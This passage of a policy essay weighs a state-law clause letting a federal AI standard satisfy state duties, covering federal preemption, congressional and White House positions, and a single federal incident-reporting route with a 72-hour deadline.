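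Advocates of a single rule have better objections to the clause itself. Three agencies can reach different decisions about the same federal standard, act months apart, or designate different versions of it. Even if all three approved it on the same day, most of the duties in California's and New York's laws would remain.

The clause therefore does little about duplication outside Illinois. It is more useful as evidence that the states are willing to cooperate with a federal regulator, which could matter to members of Congress who dislike preemption but worry about conflicting rules. There seem to be many such members. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Jung notes that Anthropic has argued for courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of state authority.

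The argument about uniformity is also about how strict the national rule should be. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports that the White House wants a "minimally burdensome" rule, though its March framework would let states keep enforcing laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. The clause offers almost nothing to people who want a lighter national rule, because a weaker federal standard can't qualify. It is more useful to people who want a strong national rule without duplicate paperwork.

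Congress could replace the three separate state decisions with a much narrower law than the current proposals. The law could let one report to a federal agency satisfy every state's incident-reporting duty and require the agency to forward the report to the states immediately. Developers would then have one form and one deadline, and the other duties in the state laws would remain. But if the federal deadline were longer than 72 hours, New York and Illinois could receive reports later than they chose to require, and their agencies could not object as they can under the clause.
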